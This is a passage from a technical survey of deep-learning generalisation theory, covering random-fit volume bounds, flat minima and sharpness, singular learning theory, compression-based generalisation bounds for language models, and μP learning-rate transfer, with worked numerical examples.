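This is plausible, but the trend is less clear than it looks. Between 300 and 600 images, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six combinations of dataset and network. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, the basic network's random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiment doesn't show what happens with 50,000 images, or with weights that can take more than two values.

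### Counting copies of a small network

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that a randomly drawn network generalises when it fits the training data, provided that a small enough network, the teacher, could have produced the labels. They draw each weight of the random network, the student, uniformly from Q values, including zero. The student has as many layers as the teacher but more units.

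Let p be the probability that a single random draw computes the same function as the teacher. Such a draw always fits the training data, so guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average. Now consider a draw that would be wrong on 10% of new inputs. It fits n training examples with probability 0.9^n, so the expected number of these bad fits among 1/p draws is about 0.9^n/p. This becomes small once n is somewhat larger than 10 · log(1/p). For a general error rate ε, the number of examples needed is about

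log(1/p)/ε.

What remains is to show that p isn't too small. The student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's and all its other units have output weights of zero. The input weights of those other units can then have any values, so each small network has a huge number of copies inside the large one. With one hidden layer, d inputs, w teacher units and W student units, a copy requires particular values for only

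w(d + 1) + W + 1

of the student's weights and offsets, so p is at least Q raised to minus this number. For d = 784 (the pixels of an MNIST image), w = 10 and W = 1,000, that is 8,851 out of 786,001. The number of examples needed depends on the smaller figure.

In deeper networks, copying the teacher fixes more weights, because each unit that copies a teacher unit must take no input from the extra units in the layer below. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce the number of fixed weights by giving every hidden unit a single multiplier that can switch it off. The theorem still assumes that a small teacher exists, and nobody knows how small a network for recognising cats could be.

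### Continuous weights and wrong labels

This count fails for continuous weights, because a random draw has zero probability of making any weight exactly zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solved the problem for ReLU networks of any depth. In its construction, the weights copied from the small network can vary slightly, as long as the small network's outputs hardly change. The extra units have strongly negative offsets and only tiny weights from the copied units, so their ReLUs always output zero. Their outgoing weights can then take any value, because they only multiply zeros. All these ranges have positive width, so the copies have positive volume.

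Suppose a network of width w and depth d can produce the labels to a chosen precision. Madhow and Wang proved that a random fit in a network of width W and depth D then misses that precision on a share of new inputs of at most about

wdWD/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. For w = 5, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, this is 15,000/n, or 25% with 60,000 examples. If there are ten inputs and one output, the small network has 120 parameters and the large one has 92,100, so the large network has more parameters than examples.

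The omitted factors matter, however. If the weights and inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the precision is 0.01, the logarithmic term raises the 15,000 to about 344,000, before the constant is included. For a network of this size, the full bound therefore guarantees nothing until there are many more examples than parameters. The comparison improves with width, because the bound grows in proportion to W while the number of parameters grows roughly as W². At W = 10,000, the bound without the constant is about 34 million, and the network has about 900 million parameters.

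Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the training labels. For the proof, they add a narrow spike to the small network's output at each wrong label, so that it fits those labels but is still right almost everywhere else. They then count copies of this enlarged network. The bound becomes about

W(wD + m)d/n.

With the same widths and depths, 50 wrong labels double it. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the error bound can't fall much below W times that share. For a width of 100, the bound is therefore useless once more than about 1% of the labels are wrong.

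### Width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved a negative result about matrix factorisation in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*. As in matrix completion, a product of matrices must recover a low-rank table, but each measurement is a weighted sum of the table's entries, and there may be a nonlinear function between the matrices. The network's width is the inner dimension of the product.

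As the width grows, the chance that a random fit has a low error on the unmeasured part of the table provably approaches the chance for a single random draw that ignores the data. This is because each entry of a very wide product is a sum of many random terms, so the entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. Matching the measurements then gives no information about the rest of the table. Gradient descent, however, provably recovers the table in one such case, where the product has two matrices, the starting weights are small and the measurements are suitable.

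The network with weights of −1, 0 and 1 behaves similarly. If the true rule is max(0, x) and the only example is x = 1, a random fit is right 71% of the time with two hidden units, 56% with three and about 8% with 100. As the network gets wider, its output for negative inputs is a sum over more units that the example doesn't constrain. With continuous weights that start small enough, gradient descent learns a function close to max(0, x) at any width, because the units that respond to negative inputs get no gradient and their weights stay small.

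Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that if the true table has rank 1, random fits recover it with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of matrices grows. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions far more than others, so the product is almost always close to rank 1. A product that also matches the measurements is therefore likely to be close to the true table. This theorem is narrower than the one about width because it requires a product without nonlinear functions, suitable measurements, and weights rescaled so that the product has norm 1.

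In experiments on 5 × 5 tables with 15 measurements, random fits got worse with width and better with depth, as predicted. Experiments on images gave different results:

| Experiment | Random fits in wider networks | Random fits in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | About the same | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Slightly better in five of six comparisons | Mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | Worse | Better |

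Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but not when chosen at random from those that fit the training data, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser.

The theorems don't conflict, because Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements fixed as the width grows, while the bounds of Buzaglo and colleagues and of Madhow and Wang require more examples. With a fixed number of examples, those bounds eventually guarantee nothing. In the small network, adding the example x = −1 with target 0 makes every fit compute max(0, x), whatever the width. Madhow and Wang's bound also weakens with depth, but this doesn't contradict the depth theorem, because a weaker upper bound on the error doesn't mean the error is larger.

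The assumptions differ in other ways too. The width theorem covers functions such as tanh, for which reversing the input's sign reverses the output's, but not the ReLU, so Madhow and Wang's way of switching off extra units can't be used. The theorem also fixes in advance how closely the measurements must match. Alexander and colleagues test the fit only on measurements perpendicular to the training ones, whereas the counting theorems use new examples from the same source as the training data. None of this shows whether the counting theorems or the width theorem better describes an ordinary image network trained on ordinary amounts of data.

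### Finding a fit is a separate problem

Even if the volume hypothesis is true, it can't explain why gradient descent finds a fit so quickly. Parity clearly shows the difference between finding a fit and generalising from it. A network with 25 hidden ReLUs and whole-number weights between −64 and 63 can compute the parity of 25 bits out of 50. By Buzaglo and colleagues' bound, a random network that fits about 110,000 examples, with 1,000 hidden units and weights from this range, would then be at least 90% accurate.

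Gradient descent from an ordinary random start doesn't learn this parity, so here it can't be selecting fits in proportion to their volume. But guess and check would be useless in practice. The proof guarantees only that each draw computes the right function with a probability of at least about 10^−4,800.

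## Do flat regions of the loss explain generalisation?

Many researchers have thought that flat minima predict better on new data, and some have built optimisers to look for them. A minimum is flat if the weights can move some distance before the training loss rises much, and sharp if a small movement raises it a lot. This idea is older than the volume hypothesis and considers only the area around a single solution, whereas the volume hypothesis counts every weight setting that fits the data.

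### Imprecise weights need fewer bits

In the mid-1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and more fully in a 1997 paper, that a solution that tolerates imprecise weights has a shorter description. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If it can be wrong by 0.1 in either direction without harm, there are only ten values to choose from, and specifying one takes about 3.3 bits. If it can be wrong by only 0.001, there are 1,000 values, and specifying one takes about 10 bits.

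Short descriptions help because there are few of them. If people fix the code before seeing the data, at most 2^K solutions have a description of K bits. The same kind of count as for random fits shows that, with more than about 7 times K training examples, any of these solutions that is wrong on 10% of new inputs is unlikely to fit all the examples by accident. A million weights at 3.3 bits each would therefore need more than 20 million examples. The guarantee also covers only short descriptions, and solutions with long ones may still predict well.

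Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added the number of bits to the loss as a penalty. In one test, they trained small networks on 200 noisy points, where no method could achieve an error rate below 9.27%. Ordinary training ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above this limit, and training with the penalty ended at most 0.25 points above it. The penalty also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the gain may have come from the smaller network.

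### Large and small batches

The idea became popular again when Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used it to explain why training with large batches often gave worse results. They trained each of six networks with both batches of 256 examples and batches of a tenth of the training set. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest training loss, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

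| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
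| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Nearly all the runs fitted their training data almost perfectly. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise from small batches pushes the weights out of narrow valleys but not wide ones.

In every row, small batches gave a flatter and more accurate network. But the difference in sharpness was a poor guide to the difference in accuracy. On MNIST, the large-batch solution was about 170 times as sharp as the small-batch one but only 0.2 percentage points less accurate. For the shallow network on CIFAR-100, the large-batch solution was only nine times as sharp but three points less accurate.

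Batch size affects more than the flatness of the region that training reaches. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that the weights moved further from their starting point with small batches. Large batches also mean fewer steps per pass through the training set, only ten if each batch holds a tenth of the data. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, later experiments eliminated the generalisation gap by training with large batches for more steps. The survey also reports ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, using a learning rate that started low and then rose to a level set higher for larger batches.

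### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that networks computing the same function can differ in sharpness. For example, in the network h(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 can change the sharpness, but the output stays the same for every x, and so does the error on new data.

The curvature does change. With input 2 and target 3, the loss is (2w₁w₂ − 3)² for positive w₁. At a minimum, the second derivative is 8w₂² along w₁ and 8w₁² along w₂.

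| Weights | Curvature along w₁ | Curvature along w₂ | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1.5 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.15 | 0.18 | 800 | about 800 |

Dinh and colleagues proved that the same trick can make any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp, unless its Hessian is zero. Defining flatness as the volume of the connected low-loss region around a minimum doesn't help. The two minima in the table lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1.5, which is infinitely long. The region around it has infinite area, so every minimum is infinitely flat by this definition.

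Training itself can produce the same differences in sharpness, although nobody rescales a network like this afterwards. Gradient flow preserves w₁² − w₂², so runs with different starting weights can learn the same function and end with very different sharpness.

The objection implies that a sharp minimum may generalise perfectly well, but it could still be true that the flattest minima generalise well, because sharpness has a lower limit. In the example, that limit is 24, reached when the two weights are equal. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) likewise shows that in deep linear networks the sharpness of a minimum can be arbitrarily high but has a lower limit.

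### Measures that ignore scale

One reply is to measure movements relative to the size of each weight. In adaptive sharpness, a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. For small movements, this is equivalent to multiplying each curvature by the square of its weight. In the table above, 18 × 1² and 0.18 × 10² are both 18, as are 8 × 1.5² and 800 × 0.15², so the two versions of the network are equally sharp by this measure.

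Even adaptive sharpness can fall without any change in a classifier's decisions. With the logistic loss, the curvature for an example with a large margin m is about e^(−m). Doubling the weights of a linear classifier raises a margin from 5 to 10, which divides the curvature by about 150. Adaptive sharpness multiplies the curvature by the squared weight, which is now four times larger, so it still falls by a factor of about 37. Some researchers therefore divide the network's outputs by their spread before measuring sharpness.

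### Sharpness-aware training

If flatness improves generalisation, an optimiser that favours flat regions should produce networks that perform better on new data. Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which is designed to lower the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. Each step moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

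SAM often improves accuracy, but flatness may not be the reason. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using the same ten random starts for each method. They measured sharpness in two ways designed not to change when layers are rescaled. Higher numbers mean sharper minima in both columns.

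| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The table shows that a network doesn't need low sharpness to generalise well, since the flattest networks generalised worst. It is weaker evidence about networks with the same training loss, because the augmented networks fitted the original training images less closely, and both sharpness measures shrink as the training loss approaches zero. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, SAM alone made the networks both slightly flatter and more accurate.

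In a more controlled experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two rings of points. As the rings were moved closer together, the minima became sharper, but every network still classified all the test points correctly. Sharpness in this experiment reflected how narrow the gap between the classes was.

### A larger test

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on large networks, with and without rescaled outputs. They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the sharper of two networks always has the higher test error, −1 if it always has the lower, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

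- Among 56 Vision Transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- They also compared 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures with captions, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness didn't predict the error on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On sketches and other unusual pictures, the flatter models were consistently worse.
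- Fifty copies of the language model BERT differed only in their random seeds. On one set of unusual sentences their errors ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation with sharpness was never above 0.04.

These networks don't always fit their training data completely, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones did clearly better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between flatness and performance was weakly positive in one comparison (0.30) and negative in another (−0.36). For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

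The learning rate explains much of this. Higher learning rates η tend to produce flatter solutions, as expected given that full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability holds the sharpness near 2/η. When people train a ResNet from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalisation too, so flatter solutions tend to be more accurate. When they fine-tune CLIP, a high learning rate damages the features it learned from a much larger dataset, so flatter solutions tend to be less accurate.

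Even in a simple model, the right measure of flatness depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear predictor in which each weight is a product of two parameters. With suitable scaling and inputs, the average rise in loss under small random movements of the parameters is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst-case rise is proportional to the largest absolute weight. The weights (0, 2.5) are therefore flatter on average than (1, 2), because their sum is 2.5 rather than 3, but sharper in the worst case, because their maximum is 2.5 rather than 2. The average rise is the better guide to generalisation when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case rise is better when all of them matter about equally.

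Anyone claiming that flat minima generalise better therefore needs to specify the measure of flatness, the data and the networks being compared. The claim is sometimes right for networks that differ only in the optimiser's settings.

### More data, sharper solutions

Comparing networks trained on different amounts of data gives the opposite result. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, networks trained on 60 MNIST images reached a test accuracy of about 68%, and networks trained on all 60,000 reached about 98%. Both fit the 60 images. The researchers moved each network's weights in 500 random directions and measured how far they could go before the loss on those 60 images reached 0.1. The networks trained on all 60,000 images reached that loss after much smaller moves, even though they generalised better.

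Adding images with wrong labels shrank the low-loss region around the solution even further, so most sharp solutions probably generalise poorly. On a fixed dataset, SAM and small batches led to solutions that had larger low-loss regions and were more accurate. These results fit the description-length argument reasonably well, because a solution that captures more about digits should take more bits to describe, and 60 images are too few to justify many bits.

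Results on grokking, or delayed generalisation, seem to conflict. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found that the volume around the solution shrank steadily during training on modular addition while test accuracy rose. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, found that relative flatness consistently predicted generalisation. When they penalised flat solutions, generalisation came later, even on tasks where grokking doesn't normally occur. The findings may both be right, because relative flatness involves only the weights between the last hidden layer and the output, while the volume involves every weight. Han and colleagues' intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but a delay doesn't show that flatness is necessary.

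### How many directions are sharp

Some theorems do connect generalisation with curvature. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, considered regression with noisy targets and weight decay of strength λ. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, G the average of ggᵀ over the training inputs, and H the Hessian of the penalised loss. They define an effective dimension,

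D = trace of (H⁻¹G)²,

and prove that the expected gap between training and test loss is at most of the order of √(D/n), given bounded training loss and some regularity conditions. The test uses the same inputs with fresh noise.

If the model is linear in its weights, each eigenvalue μ of G adds (μ/(μ + λ))² to D. For λ = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 10 adds 0.998 and an eigenvalue of 0.0001 adds 0.0001. Raising the first eigenvalue from 10 to 1,000 barely changes D, so the bound depends on how many directions are sharp and hardly at all on how sharp the sharpest one is.

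Kharel and colleagues also list earlier guarantees for flat solutions. For ReLU networks with a single input, the error away from the edges of the data falls roughly as n^(−4/5), where n is the number of training examples. With d inputs, the bound on the gap between training and test error falls only as n^(−1/(2d+4)). For ten inputs, halving that bound takes about 17 million (2^24) times as many examples.

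### Where flat directions cross

The effective dimension requires an invertible Hessian. Without a penalty on the weights, a ReLU network's Hessian at a minimum generally has zero eigenvalues, so it can't be inverted. Some of this flatness comes from how the network is parameterised. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each hidden unit can be rescaled separately, so a network with 1,000 hidden ReLUs has 1,000 directions in which its weights can change without changing its output.

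Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with such cases by using volume instead of curvature. Suppose the network h(x) = w₂w₁x has to output 0 for the input 2. Its loss is 4w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The minima form two lines that cross at the origin, where all the second derivatives are zero. Moving both weights by 0.5 from the origin raises the loss to 0.25, although judging by curvature alone, both would be completely free to change.

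The table compares w₁²w₂², the loss without its factor of 4, with an ordinary bowl, w₁² + w₂². Both weights range from −1 to 1, and the table gives the share of this square where each function is below ε.

| ε | w₁² + w₂² | w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

For the bowl, the share is proportional to ε. For the crossing lines, it shrinks as √ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent of ε is the learning coefficient, which is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the crossing. At an ordinary minimum, each curved direction adds 1/2 to the coefficient, so a model with k weights has a coefficient of k/2. The Hessian has no curved directions at the crossing, so the same rule would give 0 there instead of 1/2.

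Rescaling w₁ and w₂ doesn't affect the coefficient, because it stretches or squeezes a small region by a fixed factor, which leaves the exponent unchanged. Dinh and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't apply.

The coefficient matters for Bayesian learning, which averages over all weight settings instead of choosing one. Let L be the average over n examples of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Bayesian learning then gives each setting a weight proportional to e^(−nL), multiplied by its initial probability. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum hardly count. Around a minimum with learning coefficient c, the settings that do count have a volume of about n^(−c), so together they have a weight of about e^(−nL) · n^(−c). The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy,

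F ≈ nL + c · log n,

and Bayesian learning favours the region where F is lowest.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 200. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,460 and 2,740, so the simpler region has the lower free energy. With a million examples, they are about 100,700 and 92,800, so the more accurate region does. The switch comes at about 180,000 examples. This resembles the experiments on MNIST, where more data led to solutions with less room around them.

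Watanabe also proved that, under certain conditions, the average loss of Bayesian predictions on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about c/n. The 2012 ImageNet winner had 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images. If its minimum were an ordinary bowl, c would be half the number of weights and c/n would be 25, while guessing among 1,000 categories has a loss of only 6.9. The theorem could help to explain such a network only if c were far below half the number of weights. Nobody can calculate c exactly for most real networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones.

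### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The main gap in this theory is that its theorems concern Bayesian learning with a fixed network and a growing number of examples. SGD follows a single path from one starting point, and nobody has proved that it favours regions of low free energy.

There is some evidence that it does in small models. In 2023 Chen, Lau and colleagues studied a tiny network that must store several features in two hidden units. They worked out which arrangements of the features are critical points of the loss, and found that the same arrangements shape both Bayesian learning and SGD. Both moved from regions with high loss and a low learning coefficient to regions with lower loss and a higher coefficient. This change came with more examples in Bayesian learning and with more training steps in SGD, so the match is an analogy between two different processes.

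In other cases, SGD and Bayesian learning give different results. Guess and check is a simple form of Bayesian learning, and in Peleg and Hein's experiments SGD did much better than guess and check when it started from small weights. The difference is clearer for parity of many bits. When there are too many examples to memorise, the weights that compute the right parity have by far the lowest free energy, so Bayesian learning would find them, but gradient descent from an ordinary random start doesn't. A theorem extending the results for Bayesian learning to SGD would therefore need conditions on the data or the starting weights that exclude parity.

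## What would count as an explanation, and is there one already?

Researchers disagree about whether anyone understands deep learning, partly because they expect different things from an explanation. Some want a theorem that guarantees a result whenever its conditions hold, such as convergence for very wide networks. Others want a numerical prediction made before the experiment, as the central flow provides for the swings at the edge of stability. Still others want to know which ingredients learning depends on. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by removing the correlations from their artificial task while keeping its grammar, and deep networks no longer learned it.

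An explanation can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Scaling laws predict the loss of large models well, although nobody knows why they hold. A guarantee can be correct but useless for predicting what a particular network will do.

### The case that generalisation is not mysterious

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists have had the tools to explain generalisation for decades. Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks can fit random labels and yet predict well after training on true ones. Wilson gets the same behaviour from a polynomial of degree 150 by adding a penalty to its loss. The penalty multiplies the square of the coefficient on xʲ by γʲ, with γ above 1. For γ = 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty on an equal coefficient of x. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve,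 but it can also pass through every point of pure noise. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, because the penalty favours simple fits but still lets the model represent almost anything.

He makes the same argument about double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets more parameters. It became well known in 2019, but Wilson traces it back to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, and he reproduces it in a linear model whose features are noisy copies of the target. Suppose there are 100 training examples, the target has variance 1, and each feature is the target plus its own noise of variance 1. The expected squared error of the least-norm fit on new examples is then approximately:

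| Features | Error on new examples |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 49 | 0.04 |
| 98 | 1.0 |
| 110 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

With 98 features, the model has just enough freedom to match nearly all the accidents of the training data, and it needs large weights to do so. It does no better than always predicting zero. With more than 100 features, infinitely many settings fit perfectly, and the one with the smallest norm spreads its weight over many features, so their noise averages out. (Some of the second fall is due to the extra information. Even an ideal predictor would improve from 0.02 with 49 features to 0.001 with 1,000.)

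So neither phenomenon is unique to neural networks. In these examples, the preference for simple fits comes from either a penalty that Wilson wrote down or the least norm, but nobody has found the equivalent for deep nonlinear networks.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that puzzles such as double descent and grokking deserve separate explanations, because they see little evidence that either occurs in real applications.

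### A guarantee from the length of a description

Wilson's main evidence is a type of generalisation bound, a guaranteed limit on the error on new data. Before seeing the data, give every possible network h a probability P(h), with the total at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every network satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

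The proof is short. For one network h fixed in advance, the chance that the training error is below the true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). We can choose t separately for each network so that this bound equals P(h) · δ. The chances for all the networks add up to at most δ, so the guarantee also covers whichever network training finds.

If a network has a description of K bits, we can set P(h) to 2^(−K), which makes log(1/P(h)) about 0.69K. The size of the saved file can serve as K, apart from a small correction. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, so a huge network with a short description gets a good guarantee.

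Unlike a bound based on capacity, this one can give different values for true and random labels. A network that fits 50,000 random CIFAR10 labels must contain all of them, since anyone with the network and the images could recover the labels. Storing them takes about 166,000 bits, so the bound on the gap between training and test error exceeds 100%. For the bound to be at most 10 percentage points, with δ = 5%, the network's description must be shorter than about 1,440 bits.

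Since 1,440 bits is only 180 bytes, useful bounds need severe compression or a better formula. PAC-Bayes bounds save bits by describing a whole region of good weights instead of a single setting. Wilson cites a 2022 bound under which a network with millions of parameters has at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

### Numbers for language models

A bound on a language model's loss is vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from guessing every token at random. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds, including one for a model with more than 800 million parameters. It counted each document as one example. Because there are far fewer documents than parameters, the models had to be compressed so heavily that they produced ungrammatical text.

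Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they only had to round the weights of existing models to between two and four bits each. Their bounds covered models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which writes good text. But the bounds apply only to new next tokens in contexts from the training data.

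Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this kind of bound and applied it to a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter, three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Describing this model takes about 0.1 nats per training token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound multiplies this by the loss from random guessing, about 11, which gives roughly 1.2. Smaller terms, including one for rounding the weights, bring the total to about 1.8 nats per token.

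The training loss is about 2, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8. A loss of 2 is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45, compared with 50,000 for random guessing. The guarantee is therefore much better than random guessing, but it is loose, because the actual gap between training and test loss is usually tiny, as Finzi and colleagues note.

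Other bounds are only modestly better than guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports bounds of 14.8 bits per token for GPT-2 Small and 13.6 for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.6 and 18.0 for guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that bounds are harder to prove for reinforcement learning because the model produces its own training data, so the examples are not independent draws from a fixed source.

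### A good classifier with no useful bound

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found a limit on bounds based on uniform convergence, the property behind the classical capacity theorem. Uniform convergence means that training error and true error are close for every function in a class at once. Researchers had hoped to make such bounds useful by counting only the functions that gradient descent reaches.

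Their counterexample is a linear classifier. Each of m training inputs has a signal part, which reveals the label, and a noise part with many more than m dimensions. The classifier takes one gradient step from zero. On a new input, its output times the correct label is about 4, all of it from the signal, because the new noise is almost perpendicular to everything the classifier has stored. On a training input, the noise matches what the classifier has stored and adds 32, for a total of 36.

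If we reverse the noise in every training input but keep the signals and labels, the output becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. This reversed dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound has to hold for nearly all likely datasets, including reversed ones, so it can't guarantee a gap much below 100%, even though the classifier makes almost no errors on new data. The bound stays this weak even if the class contains only classifiers with very low test error.

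Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two spheres. They also showed that some published bounds based on the size of the weights get worse with more data. On MNIST, with a batch size of 1, ten times as many examples cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of about 4.8. (With larger batches, the bounds behaved better.)

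This doesn't contradict the description-length bounds. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a simple classifier with a good bound, but that bound can't be extended to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that compression works similarly in deep networks, by removing meaningless details. If so, the successful bounds explain why the compressed network generalises but leave open why the original does. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well, and the rounded language models are ones people use. That is a fair answer for those models, but it doesn't show that the bounds cover the original network.

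### Why is the description short?

The bounds can be computed only after training, from the network's compressed file size and its training loss. They guarantee that a network which fits and compresses well will generalise, but they do not explain why gradient descent produces such a network.

Finzi and colleagues made some progress by estimating how much information training puts into a model. In their method, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models and train them on each token after it is sent. Sending a token takes as many nats as the model's loss on it at that moment. The total for the whole text, minus the nats needed to send the same text with the finished model, gives an estimated upper limit on the information in the model. For Pythia, a family of open language models, this limit grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the limit per parameter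 was lower for larger models. But the limit is calculated from the loss curve, and nobody knows why the curve has that shape. Finzi and colleagues write that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

Wilson also calls it an open question why larger models seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions. He suggests that such solutions take up more of the parameter space and cites the guess-and-check experiments as evidence, though Peleg and Hein's later results weaken that evidence. He also considers it unclear why neural networks learn features so efficiently. His claim that generalisation is not mysterious is therefore much stronger if an explanation means a guarantee than if it has to identify what in the architecture, the data or the optimiser makes the description short.

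### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want predictions, and they propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would calculate average quantities such as the loss or the sharpness instead of following every weight. They point out that the rules of training are fully known and that anyone can measure every weight and gradient, so the obstacle is complexity.

Their best practical example is the transfer of learning rates between networks of different widths. Suppose a hidden unit adds up n inputs of size about 1. Its random starting weights are about 1/√n in size, with mixed signs, so the sum is also about 1. With Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate η at each step, and these movements tend to line up with the inputs, so they can change the sum by about n × η. The same learning rate of 0.001 can therefore change the sum by about 1 in a network of width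 1,000 and by about 10 in one of width 10,000.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, corrects for this by scaling the learning rates and starting weights with width, so that the features in every layer change by a moderate amount however wide the network is. The theory implies that the best base learning rate should be nearly the same for narrow and wide networks.

Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 with transformers trained on Wikipedia text. As the networks got wider, the best learning rate fell with the usual scaling but stayed almost constant with μP. People could therefore find it on a small network, using less compute, and reuse it on a large one. According to a 2026 blog post by Imbue, an AI company where Simon works, developers now use μP to train production-scale language models.

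This is a success for theory, but a limited one. The theory doesn't predict how well the network will perform or the best learning rate, which someone still has to find by trial and error. The derivation also assumes infinite width, but transfer is useful only if the best learning rate stabilizes at much smaller widths. Simon and colleagues say the theory doesn't fully explain why it does.

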